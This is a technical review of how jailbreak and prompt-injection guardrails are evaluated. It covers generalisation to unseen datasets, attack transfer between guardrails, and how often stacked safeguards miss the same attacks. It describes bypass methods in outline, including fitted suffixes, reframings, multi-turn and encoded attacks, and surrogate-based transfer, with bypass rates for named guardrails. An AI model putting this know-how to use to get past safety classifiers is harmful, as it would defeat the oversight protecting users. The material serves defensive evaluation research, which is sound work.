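A detector can fail on a new test set because it was built for a different task. Protect AI built its detector to find prompt injections. *GuardNet* (2026) reports that this detector had a perfect score on a test set that overlapped with public data and a score of zero on 200 prompts from JailbreakBench, and presents this as evidence of memorisation. But the JailbreakBench prompts are plain requests, half of them harmful, and a detector that was never meant to flag such requests would score zero on them with or without contamination. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, also found that the detector caught none of the plainly harmful requests in a much larger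 collection.

### Attacks from an unfamiliar source

A guardrail can also do misleadingly well on prompts it has never seen if they come from the same source as its training data. *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (Zizzo, Cornacchia et al., 2024), an early benchmark of 18 defences, addressed this problem and reported that simple baselines could compete with more elaborate defences on unfamiliar attacks. A longer version (Zizzo et al., 2025) gives the details for 15 defences.

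The IBM Research team trained several simple classifiers on 18 datasets and tested them on prompts from nine others. One classifier was a fine-tuned version of DeBERTa, a language model small enough to run in about half a gigabyte of memory. It caught 96% of attacks from the familiar datasets and 91% from the unfamiliar ones. Its precision, the share of flagged prompts that were attacks, fell from 98% to 53%. Given the number of prompts in each set, that implies its false positive rate rose from about 0.4% to 2.9%. The change of datasets therefore mostly hurt harmless users, whose prompts were wrongly flagged more often. Meta's much larger Llama Guard 2 caught only 50% of attacks from the nine unfamiliar datasets, with a false positive rate of about 2.2%.

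The simplest classifier, which checked only which words a prompt contained, did less well on unfamiliar attacks. It caught 40% of them, compared with 62% of the familiar ones.

Zizzo and colleagues conclude that either the public datasets represent the variety of real jailbreaks and small classifiers can compete with large guardrails using far less compute, or the datasets are too narrow to reveal any advantage that large guardrails have. The second possibility seems at least as likely, because the unfamiliar set had only 376 attacks, many of them role-play jailbreaks much like those in the training data. The team could also be sure only that the attacks were new to the classifiers it had trained, since other developers may have used the same datasets.

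Fomin, of the security company Zenity, tested the effect of the source more thoroughly. He took 18 datasets with 105,000 prompts in all, repeatedly training linear probes on 17 and testing them on the one left out. He measured AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt. With Llama-3.1-8B as the underlying model, the usual method of testing on new prompts from the training datasets gave an AUC of 0.996. Testing on left-out datasets gave 0.912, which is 8.4 points lower. The probe therefore ranked the two prompts in the wrong order 8.8% of the time instead of 0.4%, or 22 times as often. Across four models, the drop in AUC ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points.

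A likely reason is that many datasets contain only attacks or only harmless text. If all the emails in the training data are harmless, a classifier can do well by learning that emails are harmless. Fomin found that a simple classifier could tell which dataset a prompt came from 96.6% of the time, but he does not claim to have proved that this is the cause. When he removed 14 features that appeared to be such shortcuts, the AUC hardly changed, and none of seven standard remedies closed the gap.

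Fomin controlled the probes' training data, so contamination cannot explain this result as it might explain Young's. *CorrectGuard* (2026) uses the same method, leaving out one of 13 datasets at a time, to test a system that estimates whether a guardrail's verdict is right.

### Unfamiliar kinds of attack

Wang and colleagues compared guardrails on security, efficiency and utility together. They ran nine kinds of attack against Llama-3-8B with 13 guardrail configurations, and also measured delay, memory use and false positives. These are the bypass rates for three guardrails that screened only the prompt:

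| Attack | Prompt Guard | WildGuard | GuardReasoner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks collected from the web | 0% | 3% | 1% |
| Harmful requests in Bengali | 100% | 80% | 35% |
| Prepared multi-turn conversations | 99.5% | 76% | 74% |
| Adaptive multi-turn attack | 100% | 98% | 96% |
| Average of all nine attacks | 60% | 35% | 28% |

The web jailbreaks came from a public collection that Young also used. All three guardrails caught nearly all of them but missed most of the multi-turn attacks. The adaptive attack succeeded 91% of the time with no guardrail and at least as often with 11 of the 13 configurations. The best configuration lowered its success rate to 64%. In Bengali, many attacks bypassed the guardrails but did little harm because the target model refused almost every request.

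GuardReasoner, which writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, had the lowest average attack success rate, 13.5% compared with 23.7% for the unguarded model. It was also among the slowest and used the most memory. Wang and colleagues ranked the guardrails by combining five measures with equal weight, and this version of GuardReasoner came last. Prompt Guard came first because it is fast, small and rarely blocks harmless prompts, even though it missed 60% of attacks. An operator worried about determined attackers would need to weight the measures differently.

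Guardrails produced fewer false positives when they were given the answer as well as the prompt. On harmless requests that sound harmful, WildGuard's false positive rate fell from above 10% with the prompt alone to below 5% with both.

### Has the gap narrowed in 2026?

Islam and colleagues trained a separate version of their reasoning guardrail, ARBITER, on each of three public datasets and tested every version on all three. They report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and the share of attacks caught. On the WildGuardMix dataset, the version trained on it scored 89.1, and the other two scored 84.2 and 73.4. Across the three datasets, versions trained on a different dataset scored 5 to 16 points lower than the version trained on the one being tested. An earlier guardrail trained on the same data as the 84.2 version scored 82.1, so progress has been small.

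Part of the remaining loss arises because the datasets have different standards for what to block. The version trained on WildGuardMix blocked 38% of the harmless prompts in another dataset, AEGIS 2.0, while the version trained on AEGIS 2.0 blocked 13%. The WildGuardMix version did much better on the jailbreak dataset WildJailbreak, where it caught 96% of attacks and blocked 8% of harmless prompts. However, several of the same researchers created WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak, so the attacks were probably fairly similar to the training data.

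Guardrails do worse on disguised requests. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) evaluates a new guardrail on a wide range of public benchmarks, including tests of resistance to attack. *TRACE* (2026) tested 18 guardrails on a new benchmark, and the 8-billion-parameter version of YuFeng-XGuard was among the strongest. But on attacks that encoded the request, its F1 was only 35% for the target model's answers and 39% for the reasoning before them.

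Another approach is to retrain the guardrail quickly when a new attack appears. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that the Chinese security company Sangfor has used since April 2026. Staff confirm a new threat and supply at least 30 examples. Language models then generate about 4,000 training examples, check them, and retrain the guardrail. This takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the manual process. In two months the system handled 14 of 15 new threats without further help.

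On six of these threats, the retrained 1.7-billion-parameter guardrail beat fixed guardrails with up to 9 billion parameters. Sangfor had trained its guardrail on each threat before the test, so this result measures how fast the company can respond, not how well the guardrail generalises. Sangfor learns about new jailbreak techniques from customers' reports, its own testers, research papers and security forums, so a technique that an attacker keeps private may never trigger an update.

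### What a benchmark score predicts

A guardrail's score on a public benchmark is a good predictor of how it will handle people copying published jailbreaks. If it misses many of them, as LlamaGuard-3-8B did in Young's test, an attacker needs no skill to get past it. If it catches nearly all of them, an attacker has to find something else, and the score is very little help in predicting how hard that will be. The ranking of guardrails may also change when the attacks are novel. In Young's test, Qwen3Guard caught more of the public attacks than any other guardrail, but fewer of the novel ones than WildGuard or Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B.

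One reason is that a benchmark reports an average. If a share $q_i$ of the benchmark's attacks belongs to category $i$, and the guardrail's bypass rate there is $b_i$, then

$$\text{overall bypass rate} = \sum_i q_i b_i \le \max_i b_i$$

A benchmark's designer chooses the share $q_i$ of each attack category, but an attacker can use only the category with the highest bypass rate $b_i$. In Wang and colleagues' test, GuardReasoner's bypass rate averaged 28% across attacks and reached 96% for the worst one. On a benchmark of only the three attacks it handled best, its average would have been less than 1%.

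A guardrail's score on its worst category is therefore a better guide to how it will perform against a determined attacker than its average score, provided that the tester measures it at the threshold the operator will use. That score can still be too optimistic, because the attacker may find a category that the benchmark lacks or adapt an attack to the particular guardrail. Fomin gives the same warning about tests that hold out whole datasets, because they measure how a guardrail handles data from a new source and don't include anyone trying to defeat it.

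## Do attacks that pass one guardrail also pass another?

An attacker who cannot query a guardrail can still practise on a different one. How much the practice helps depends on whether the two guardrails make similar mistakes. Researchers measure this with a transfer matrix. Its rows are the guardrails the attacker practised on, and its columns are the guardrails the tester then tries the attacks on.

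### Reading a transfer matrix

This invented matrix gives bypass rates for three guardrails. On the diagonal, in bold, each attack meets the guardrail it was built to beat.

| Attack developed against | Tested on A | Tested on B | Tested on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (plain requests) | 5% | 8% | 60% |
| Guardrail A | **90%** | 12% | 62% |
| Guardrail B | 10% | **85%** | 61% |
| Guardrail C | 7% | 9% | **95%** |

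The attack developed against A adds only 2 points to the bypass rate on C, compared with 4 points on B. It passes C 62% of the time, but C lets through 60% of the same requests without an attack. Transfer is therefore better measured by $T_{ij} - b_j$, where $T_{ij}$ is the bypass rate on guardrail $j$ of an attack developed against guardrail $i$, and $b_j$ is the bypass rate of the same requests without an attack. This difference can be negative, because an attack that gets past one guardrail sometimes makes another more likely to block the request.

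Studies also use different denominators. Suppose an attack gets 50 of 100 harmful requests past guardrail A, and 20 of those 50 also pass guardrail B. The transfer rate is 20% of all requests, or 40% of those that passed A. If 12 of the 50 pass B with or without the attack, a tester might drop them and report that the attack got 8 of the remaining 38 past B, or 21%. All three figures are correct, but a reader who compares one study's 40% with another's 21% may wrongly conclude that the attacks transferred at different rates.

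A matrix of attack success rates also needs a baseline with no safeguard, because the target model's behaviour affects the numbers too. Alotaibi and Ahmed built such a matrix for seven safeguards around the language model Vicuna-7B and added a column for the same prompts with no safeguard. Apart from the row and column for a fine-tuned guard model, prompts succeeded about 72% of the time against the safeguard they were fitted to and 70% of the time against the others. These similar rates don't show that attacks transfer between safeguards, because the prompts succeeded 68% to 78% of the time with no safeguard. Four of the safeguards blocked almost none of the prompts, so an attacker could learn nothing from them that would carry over to another. Prompts got past the guard model only 0% to 3% of the time, whichever safeguard they were fitted to. These figures come from a single run.

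### Four guardrails that screen images

In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) found that attacks meant to cause false alarms transferred very little between four open guardrails that screen images together with text: Llama Guard 3 Vision, LLaVA-Guard, Qwen-Guard and ShieldVLM. They used one guardrail's weights to alter harmless photographs, too slightly for a person to notice, so that the guardrail would flag them whatever the user asked. Someone could spread such images online to make a competitor's service reject its customers' requests.

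The researchers tested each altered image with realistic requests they had not used to alter it. The images set off false alarms 75.6% to 85.9% of the time on the guardrail they were fitted to, but only 0.7% to 3.7% of the time on the other three. For example, images fitted to Llama Guard 3 Vision set off false alarms 0.9% of the time on LLaVA-Guard and 3.7% on Qwen-Guard. With unaltered images the rate was at most 0.4%, partly because the researchers had replaced any request that set off an alarm when paired with the original image.

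Shi and colleagues attribute the low transfer to the guardrails' different vision encoders, the components that turn an image into numbers for the language model. An alteration that makes a photograph resemble unsafe images to one encoder may not do so to another. This is plausible, since LLaVA-Guard and Qwen-Guard have similar architectures and the attacks still did not transfer between them. But the four guardrails also differ in other ways, such as their training.

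Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, tested systems that answer questions about images, changing only the encoder. Images altered to attack CLIP, a widely used encoder, produced wrong answers 35% of the time with CLIP and at most 0.6% of the time with three other encoders. Those three had all been trained to resist such alterations, though, and attacks did transfer among them. Images altered to attack one of them, FARE, succeeded 11.6% of the time on another, SimCLIP, almost as often as direct attacks on SimCLIP (12.8%). Changing the encoder can therefore stop an attack, but two encoders with similar training may still fail on the same images.

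The results of Shi's team apply to jailbreaks only by analogy. The team altered harmless images so that guardrails would block them, whereas a jailbreaker wants harmful text to pass, and text has no equivalent of an invisible change to a pixel. The team also considered low transfer an advantage, because an attacker who runs a rival service would not want to disrupt their own guardrail, so the team had little reason to look for images that would fool several guardrails at once.

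### When the guardrails have different policies

Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025), in *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, tested whether text attacks transfer between classifiers. They trained two small language models, BERT and RoBERTa, to recognise toxic writing, and used the models' gradients to swap words until the verdict changed. They then gave the texts whose verdict had changed to Llama Guard 2, which is more than 60 times as large. A text counted as transferring if Llama Guard 2 classified the original correctly and the altered version wrongly. Half of the tests used ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written statements about minority groups, and half used Jigsaw, a collection of comments written by people.

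| Classifier attacked | Transfer, all texts | Transfer, toxic texts only | Llama Guard 2 accuracy, original texts | Llama Guard 2 accuracy, altered texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, ToxiGen | 14.6% | 42.2% | 68.5% | 60.6% |
| RoBERTa, ToxiGen | 8.3% | 30.8% | 68.5% | 63.6% |
| BERT, Jigsaw | 3.1% | 26.3% | 90.5% | 88.3% |
| RoBERTa, Jigsaw | 1.8% | 18.9% | 90.5% | 90.0% |

On ToxiGen, alterations that make toxic text look harmless transferred at rates of 31% to 42%, which is not negligible. Furniturewala and Zubiaga call transfer of up to 15% negligible, but that figure is an average that also includes alterations that make harmless text look toxic, which are no use to a jailbreaker.

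Llama Guard 2 classified about 90% of the original Jigsaw comments correctly and almost as many of the altered ones. This is weak evidence of robustness, because the model caught only about 6.5% of the toxic comments, so the alterations had almost no correct detections to overturn. Its accuracy was high because it labelled nearly everything safe and more than nine tenths of the comments were harmless. Most of the toxic comments are merely rude, whereas the model's policy covers categories such as violent crime and hate.

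Llama Guard 2 misses about 93.5% of the toxic comments even when they are unaltered, so a different measure, the share of all altered toxic comments that get past it, would be around 95% and make the attack seem to transfer almost perfectly. Neither measure shows much about how well Llama Guard 2 withstands word swaps. Even the 19% to 26% for toxic Jigsaw comments rests on very few cases, because Llama Guard 2 caught only about 38 of the 583 toxic comments in the test set before they were altered.

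A tester can avoid the problem by using only requests that both guardrails' policies forbid and that both guardrails catch in plain form. If a guardrail takes its policy as part of the prompt, the tester can also try giving it the other guardrail's policy.

When Furniturewala and Zubiaga attacked Llama Guard 2 directly on ToxiGen, they succeeded with 80% of the texts. Some of those successes probably weren't caused by the attack, because Llama Guard 2 misjudged about 31% of ToxiGen texts before anyone altered them. The direct attack was still far more effective than the transferred ones, so the low transfer rates don't mean that Llama Guard 2 resists this kind of attack.

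### Earlier tests with R²-Guard

In 2024 Kang and Li tested several guardrails, including their own R²-Guard, with suffixes, strings of odd-looking text added to the end of a harmful request. They fitted the suffixes to different surrogates using gradients, and they also reported how each guardrail handled the plain requests. Converted from detection rates to bypass rates, some of their results were:

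| Suffix fitted to | ToxicChat-T5 | OpenAI moderation | Llama Guard | R²-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No suffix | 45.9% | 35.5% | 17.6% | 0% |
| Vicuna-7B, a language model | 54.9% | 47.6% | 28.9% | 0% |
| Llama Guard | 72.1% | 47.4% | 63.8% | 0% |
| A small imitation of R²-Guard | 61.8% | 49.5% | 38.8% | 2.7% |

The suffixes fitted to Llama Guard raised its bypass rate by 46 points. They also raised ToxicChat-T5's by 26 points and OpenAI's by 12, so they transferred much more than attacks did between the image guardrails.

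All five suffixes raised the bypass rate of OpenAI's classifier by 12 to 14 points, including two that Kang and Li fitted to several language models at once. The fitting may therefore not have mattered, and any strange string might have had the same effect. Testing random suffixes of the same length would show whether that is so.

R²-Guard's near-perfect column may overstate its robustness. The test contained only harmful requests, so it doesn't measure how many harmless ones each guardrail would have blocked at the shared threshold of 0.5. R²-Guard's logical rules can also raise its scores. To attack R²-Guard, Kang and Li used a 2-billion-parameter model trained to imitate it. The 2.7% measures how well suffixes transferred from that imitation, and a direct attack on R²-Guard could work better.

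### Do framings transfer better than quirks?

Many researchers expect transfer between guardrails to depend on how the attacker changes the request. A perturbation fitted to one model, such as a suffix, exploits quirks in how that model processes particular strings, which another model may not share. A reframing changes what the request appears to be about, for example by presenting it as fiction. Guardrails that learned similar policies from similar data might all misclassify it.

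*Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) distinguishes the two with a practical test: a jailbreak is "semantic" if it reads like ordinary prose and contains no short string whose removal would disable it. Fitted suffixes usually fail both conditions, since most of them are gibberish and deleting them leaves a plain request. According to the same paper, changing 10% of the characters also cuts their success rate to below 1%, as one would expect of attacks that depend on exact details.

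Some tests on target models are consistent with the hypothesis. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), suffixes fitted to a small Qwen3 model worked roughly 22% to 36% of the time on larger models in the same family, but less than 2% of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In *GUARD* (2025), role-play scenarios written for one model succeeded more than 60% of the time on every other model tested. In *LARGO* (2025), fluent suffixes transferred better than gibberish ones in eight of nine settings, although never more than 31% of the time.

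*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical reason why some attacks cannot transfer. In its example, a network turns an input $x$ into an internal representation $\phi(x)$ and then computes $f(x) = w \cdot \phi(x)$. A second network could store the same information in rotated form, as $Q^{-1}\phi(x)$, and compensate with the weights $Q^{\top}w$. The two networks then give the same output for every input, so any change to $x$ that fools one must also fool the other.

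The result is different if the attacker adds a change $\delta$ to the internal representation. The output of the original network moves by $w \cdot \delta$ and the output of the rotated one by $w \cdot (Q\delta)$. For the most damaging $\delta$ and a random rotation in $H$ dimensions, the average size of the effect on the rotated network, relative to the effect on the original, is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}}$$

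With 4,096 dimensions, that is 1.2%, and half the time the effect is in the wrong direction. Gupta and colleagues suggest that an image given to a multimodal language model acts like a change to its internal representation, because each system converts images in its own way. Text, however, is an input that all the models share. This would fit the very low transfer between the four image guardrails, and it suggests that text attacks are more likely to transfer.

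The chance that an attack that passes one guardrail also passes another varies widely. Gupta and colleagues fitted text suffixes to two models at a time and tried them on 14 others, where their success rates ranged from 0% to 100%. Success rates tended to be higher when the models were built on the same language model. Gibberish can therefore transfer very well, which is a problem for the simple version of the hypothesis. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) summarises research on image classifiers that suggests a possible reason. Different models tend to learn some of the same fragile patterns, so a whole generation of models may share a quirk.

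In *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026), fitted suffixes transferred better than fluent prompts from an automated search. In the best cases, 88% of the suffixes that had worked on a large model also worked on a tiny one. But one of those tiny models, OPT-125M, was never trained to refuse requests, so it might have answered many of them without a suffix.

Changes of framing don't always transfer either. *David vs. Goliath* (2026) reports that an automatically learned style of persuasion succeeded on two other models 56% to 58% of the time but did much worse on more cautious ones. In Kang and Li's tests of guardrails, an automated attack that writes fluent prompts raised the bypass rate of OpenAI's classifier from 35.5% to 93.2% but lowered ToxicChat-T5's from 45.9% to 33.7%.

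*Confidently Wrong* (2026) found another case, this time among prompt-injection detectors, where a change that helped attacks evade one detector exposed them to others. Adding an instruction aimed at a detector built from a chat model made that detector miss more attacks, but it made two smaller classifiers each catch over 100 attacks they had previously missed. The instruction could mislead the chat model because that model follows instructions, while the smaller classifiers react to wording typical of attacks, and the instruction added more of it. A change in meaning can transfer only to a guardrail that processes meaning in a similar way.

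### An experiment that would test the hypothesis

Most of this evidence concerns target models, whose training to refuse requests differs from a guardrail's training to classify them. The studies also use different requests, attack budgets and definitions of transfer, so the suffix results of one can't be fairly compared with the role-play results of another. The few results for guardrails often lack context. *Less Diverse, Less Safe* (2025) reports that prompts developed on a language model passed four moderation classifiers about 82% of the time on average. How much the attack contributed depends on how many of the same requests would have passed in plain form. In Kang and Li's test, the share of plain requests that passed ranged from none to almost half.

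A proper test would develop both kinds of attack, fitted perturbations and reframings, against the same guardrails. It could use eight guardrails, including some pairs that share a base model and some that share training data. The tester would set each one to block 1% of the same harmless text and use only harmful requests that all eight block in plain form. For each guardrail, the tester would develop both kinds of attack until they passed it equally often, say 70% of the time, then try the same attacks unchanged on the other seven.

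If the hypothesis is right, reframings should pass unrelated guardrails much more often than fitted perturbations do. The gap should be smaller when the guardrails share a base model, since they may share quirks. Random suffixes and harmless rewordings would serve as controls. The tester should report the result for each pair of guardrails.

The hardest part would be checking that a reframed request is still harmful. Kang and Li noticed that two automated attacks sometimes got past guardrails by weakening the request, such as by changing a gun to a water gun. Such a rewording will pass every competent guardrail and would appear in the matrix as perfect transfer. The tester would need to have people compare the reframed requests with the originals, or check that an unguarded model still gives a harmful answer.

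### The choice of surrogate

The transfer rate depends heavily on the surrogate, the classifier a tester uses to build the attack. Wang, Zheng and colleagues showed this with image classifiers. They used the same simple gradient attack throughout, with the same limit on how far it could change each pixel, and 500 images that every classifier had labelled correctly before they were altered. Images altered to fool ResNet-50, an ordinary classifier, fooled other ordinary classifiers 6.2% of the time on average. The average rose to 78.5% when the surrogate was a version of another classifier, Swin-B, that had been trained to resist attacks.

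They attribute this to differences in what each classifier is sensitive to. An ordinary classifier reacts to small changes scattered across an image, many of them in places that don't affect other classifiers. The hardened classifier reacts mainly to changes in the parts that carry meaning, such as the outline of an animal, which other classifiers also use. An attacker who practises on the hardened classifier therefore has to find changes that affect more classifiers.

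Attacks also transfer less often when they are allowed to change the image less. When the limit was cut to a quarter of its original size, the average transfer rate of the best specialised attack fell from 71.9% to 14.3%. Wang, Zheng and colleagues suspect that large changes succeed partly by damaging the image, which would make many classifiers fail even if they shared no particular weakness. Similarly, a reworded request could pass several guardrails because it has lost its harmful content.

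A poor surrogate can also make a defence look safer than it is. The same team tested purifiers, programs that try to clean an image before a classifier receives it. Attacks developed on a simple blurring filter as the surrogate got past DiffPure, a much more sophisticated purifier, only 7.4% of the time, while attacks developed on a purifier more like DiffPure succeeded 63.6% of the time.

These percentages don't carry over to guardrails. Wang, Zheng and colleagues studied defences that try to give the right label despite an attack, and they don't expect systems that only detect and reject bad inputs to share weaknesses in the same way. Guardrails are closer to the second kind. Still, the result is a good reason to distrust any transfer rate based on a single surrogate.

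Language models that operate web browsers show a similar pattern. In *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025), persuasive prompt injections that worked on GPT-5 also worked on other models 82.5% of the time on average, compared with 39.1% for those that worked on DeepSeek-R1. According to the paper, an attacker could develop attacks on the most robust model and expect them to transfer to weaker ones.

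Part of that difference may come from how the paper defines transfer, as the share of successes on one model that are also successes on another. Suppose 10 of 100 injections fool a strict model, and 50, including those 10, fool a lax one. Transfer from the strict model to the lax one is 100%, but transfer the other way is only 20%. This gap arises because the strict model filters out weaker attacks, even though no attack was developed differently. An attacker could still use the strict model as a filter, but the asymmetry does not prove that practising on it produces better attacks.

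*AnchorRep* (Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues, 2026) compared the internal similarity of language models with how well fitted suffixes transferred between them. Within a family of related models, the rank correlation was 0.91, where 1 would mean that greater similarity always went with more transfer. Between families it was −0.34, so similarity did not help find a good surrogate from another developer. An outsider who doesn't know which model a commercial guardrail is built on would do better to try several surrogates and report the result for each.

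### Low transfer does not mean a strong guardrail

A low transfer rate shows that an attack was specific to the guardrail it was developed against. Testing whether the other guardrail is strong requires attacks developed on that one. Each of the four image guardrails stopped nearly all the attacks developed on the others but let through more than three quarters of those developed on itself, so all four were weak, though to different attacks.

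Wang, Zheng and colleagues therefore divide the transfer rate by the success rate of a direct attack on the same system:

$$\text{normalised transfer} = \frac{\text{success of the transferred attack}}{\text{success of the direct attack}}$$

A 4% pass rate for a transferred attack, the figure in the off-diagonal cell, doesn't show whether the guardrail is robust to the attack method. If a direct attack passes 80% of the time, the ratio of the transferred rate to the direct rate is 0.05, and the guardrail is vulnerable to anyone who can attack it directly. If a direct attack passes only 5% of the time, the ratio is 0.8. The transferred attack then did nearly as well as possible with that method, and the low rate is some evidence that the guardrail is robust to it.

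A guardrail that stops most direct attacks of one kind may let through many more of another. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's matrix, the guard model let through 3% of the attacks developed against it, the lowest share of the seven safeguards. When they tried another attack, in which a language model rewrote its own prompts, 19% got through on a thirtieth of the search budget. Transfer rates can change just as much when only the attack method improves. *Guiding not Forcing* (2025) raised the average transfer rate of fitted suffixes between language models from 18.4% to 50.3% by removing unnecessary constraints from the fitting.

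High transfer is more informative, provided that the guardrail catches the plain requests and the reworded ones are still harmful. It shows that someone without access to the guardrail can find attacks that pass it. McKenzie and colleagues came close to showing this with a transferred attack that succeeded 33% of the time, although they used the target's components to choose the best candidates. High transfer does not show why the same attacks pass different guardrails. The cause could be a common base model, overlapping training data or a request that is hard to judge, and a developer who wants to fix the problem would need to know which.

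A low transfer rate can be enough for an attacker who can make repeated attempts. If 50 transferred attacks each had an independent 3% chance of passing an unseen guardrail, the chance that at least one passed would be about 78%. The real figure would probably be lower, because similar attacks tend to fail together. Even so, a developer who relies on low transfer also has to limit how many such attacks one person can send.

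## Does a second guardrail catch what the first one misses?

Each of the four image guardrails stopped nearly all the attacks developed against the others. This suggests running two guardrails at once and blocking a request if either one flags it. How well the pair protects depends on how often both guardrails miss the same attack and on whether an attacker can find prompts that pass both.

### The joint miss rate

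Suppose guardrail A misses a share $p_1$ of a set of attacks, and guardrail B misses a share $p_2$ of the same set. The share that both miss is

$$P(\text{both miss}) = p_1 p_2 + r\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

where $r$ is the correlation between their misses. If $r$ is 0, B is no more likely to miss an attack that A missed than any other attack. The formula is just the definition of correlation rearranged, so it holds exactly for any two guardrails tested on the same prompts.

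If each guardrail misses 5% of attacks, the result depends heavily on $r$:

| Correlation between misses | Attacks that both miss | Share of A's misses that B catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 95% |
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 86% |
| 0.25 | 1.4% | 71% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 48% |
| 1 | 5% | 0% |

A developer who multiplies the two miss rates expects 1 attack in 400 to get through, but if the misses have a correlation of 0.5, about 1 in 38 does. Adding B then nearly halves the number of successful attacks, rather than reducing it by the expected factor of 20.

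When the miss rates differ, $r$ cannot reach 1, so even a moderate correlation can mean that one guardrail misses everything the other misses. If A misses 5% of attacks and B misses 20%, a correlation of 0.46 means that B misses every attack that A misses, so adding B to A stops no additional attacks.

Two guardrails can also miss the same attacks without sharing a design flaw, because some attacks are hard for any guardrail. Suppose 90% of attacks are easy and 10% are hard. Each guardrail misses 1% of the easy attacks and 41% of the hard ones, and within each group their misses are independent. Each guardrail misses 5% of attacks overall, but 1.7% get past both, nearly seven times the 0.25% expected from multiplying the two overall miss rates. Across all attacks, the correlation between their misses is 0.3.

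In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) measured how often different checks on AI agents miss the same actions. Each check examines a proposed action, such as deleting a database, before the agent carries it out. One check was a list of 174 text patterns, and four were language models acting as judges. On 560 actions that should have been blocked, the pattern list missed 13.4% and one of the judges missed 10.5%. Together they missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent. Two judges that each missed 10.5% missed 5.2% together, compared with an expected 1.1%, which implies a correlation of about 0.43 between their misses.

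A check's own accuracy was a poor guide to how much it added. Yang extended the pattern list, which cut its miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1% when requests for human review counted as misses. But the extra patterns caught nothing that any group of three judges had let through. A crude list of 50 patterns missed 86% of the dangerous actions, yet it caught two or three of the actions that each group missed. A developer choosing a second guardrail should therefore test candidates on the attacks that get past the first.

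The comparison also depends on whether requests for human review count as misses or catches. If they count as misses, the main pattern list caught 17 to 28 of the actions that three judges let through, while a fourth judge caught 0 to 13. The pattern list's advantage mostly disappears if they count as catches.

Nobody was trying to defeat the checks in these tests. An attacker who knows the patterns on a list can easily evade it by describing an action in a way that matches none of them. Even without an attacker, the list missed 53% of the dangerous actions in a collection from subject areas the list was not written for.

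### Tailored attacks, shared prompts and the assembled system

An attacker who adapts does not send A and B a common set of prompts. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that this makes it easy to confuse three measurements:

- whether separate attacks, each tailored to one safeguard, get the same harmful requests past both;
- whether both safeguards miss the same prompt;
- how often an attacker succeeds against the assembled system.

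The joint miss formula applies only to the second measurement, but a developer ultimately cares about the third.

Imagine a filter that blocks strange-looking text and a classifier that blocks recognisably harmful text. An attacker can get past the filter by writing fluently and past the classifier by writing obscurely. Each method might work for the same 60 of 100 harmful requests, which makes the two safeguards look equally weak in the same places. But the classifier may catch all the fluent prompts, and the filter may catch all the obscure ones. These invented results for three such pairs show how the measurements can come apart:

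| Out of 100 harmful requests | Pair X | Pair Y | Pair Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate tailored attacks get the request past each safeguard | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| One of those tailored prompts passes both safeguards | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| An attacker working on both at once gets the request through | 0 | 45 | 58 |

The same 60 requests are vulnerable in all three pairs, so that figure does not predict how many of the prompts will pass both safeguards. Pairs X and Y also have the same second figure, yet Y is far weaker. For 45 requests, some wording passes both of Y's safeguards, but an attacker working on one safeguard at a time had no reason to look for it.

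Some safeguards also change the prompt or the target model's instructions, so the next safeguard receives different input than it did when tested alone. Even perfect records of separate tests are therefore not enough to determine how the whole system will behave.

### Seven safeguards on two small models

Alotaibi and Ahmed took all three measurements on a stack of seven safeguards. The one most like a commercial guardrail was a fine-tuned guard model with 8 billion parameters. Two others were probes on the target model's activations, one at an early layer and one at a middle layer, and two more were filters for unusual text. The last two did not screen the text. One was a system prompt that encourages refusal, and the other scrambled several copies of the user's prompt and took a majority vote on the target model's answers.

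The researchers mainly targeted Vicuna-7B and repeated the experiment on Llama-2-7B, which refuses harmful requests much more readily. For each safeguard, they used an automated search that was given the safeguard's identity to look for a successful prompt for each of 100 harmful requests. They ran the whole search three times with different random seeds.

The researchers correlated the attack results to test whether two safeguards were vulnerable on the same requests. The correlations ran from 0.488 to 0.646 for the 15 pairs that did not include the guard model. These correlations may not reflect weaknesses shared by the safeguards, because repeated runs of the same attack on Vicuna with no safeguard had an average correlation of 0.620 with each other.

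No pair of safeguards measurably exceeded this control. Five of the 21 pairs were above it, by at most 0.026, which is within the range of the three estimates behind the 0.620 (0.564 to 0.658). The correlations seem to be high mainly because Vicuna is easier to jailbreak on some requests than on others. When the researchers adjusted for how often each request succeeded without a safeguard, the average correlation among the 15 pairs fell by 71%, from 0.585 to 0.171.

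A correlation of 0.6 between two safeguards is uninformative unless the tester also reports what happens without them, but this doesn't mean that the safeguards fail independently.

Some safeguards blocked few or no prompts when the researchers tested them all on the same 800, collected from all the searches. One of the text filters and the early-layer probe blocked none, so both passed on Vicuna's own answers. They therefore had a correlation of exactly 1 with each other, which would normally mean that they share every weakness, but each also had a correlation of 1 with no safeguard at all. Two more safeguards blocked only 7 and 30 prompts.

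The guard model blocked 786. On the tailored attacks, its correlations with the other safeguards were low, at most 0.11. This is weak evidence that it missed different attacks than they did, because it let through so few that there was almost nothing to correlate.

### One good guard model, two attacks

Under the automated search, the guard model reduced attack success from 74% to 3%. The vote over scrambled prompts reduced it to 65%, and the other five safeguards made no measurable difference. Someone choosing safeguards based on this test would keep the guard model and could reasonably discard most of the others.

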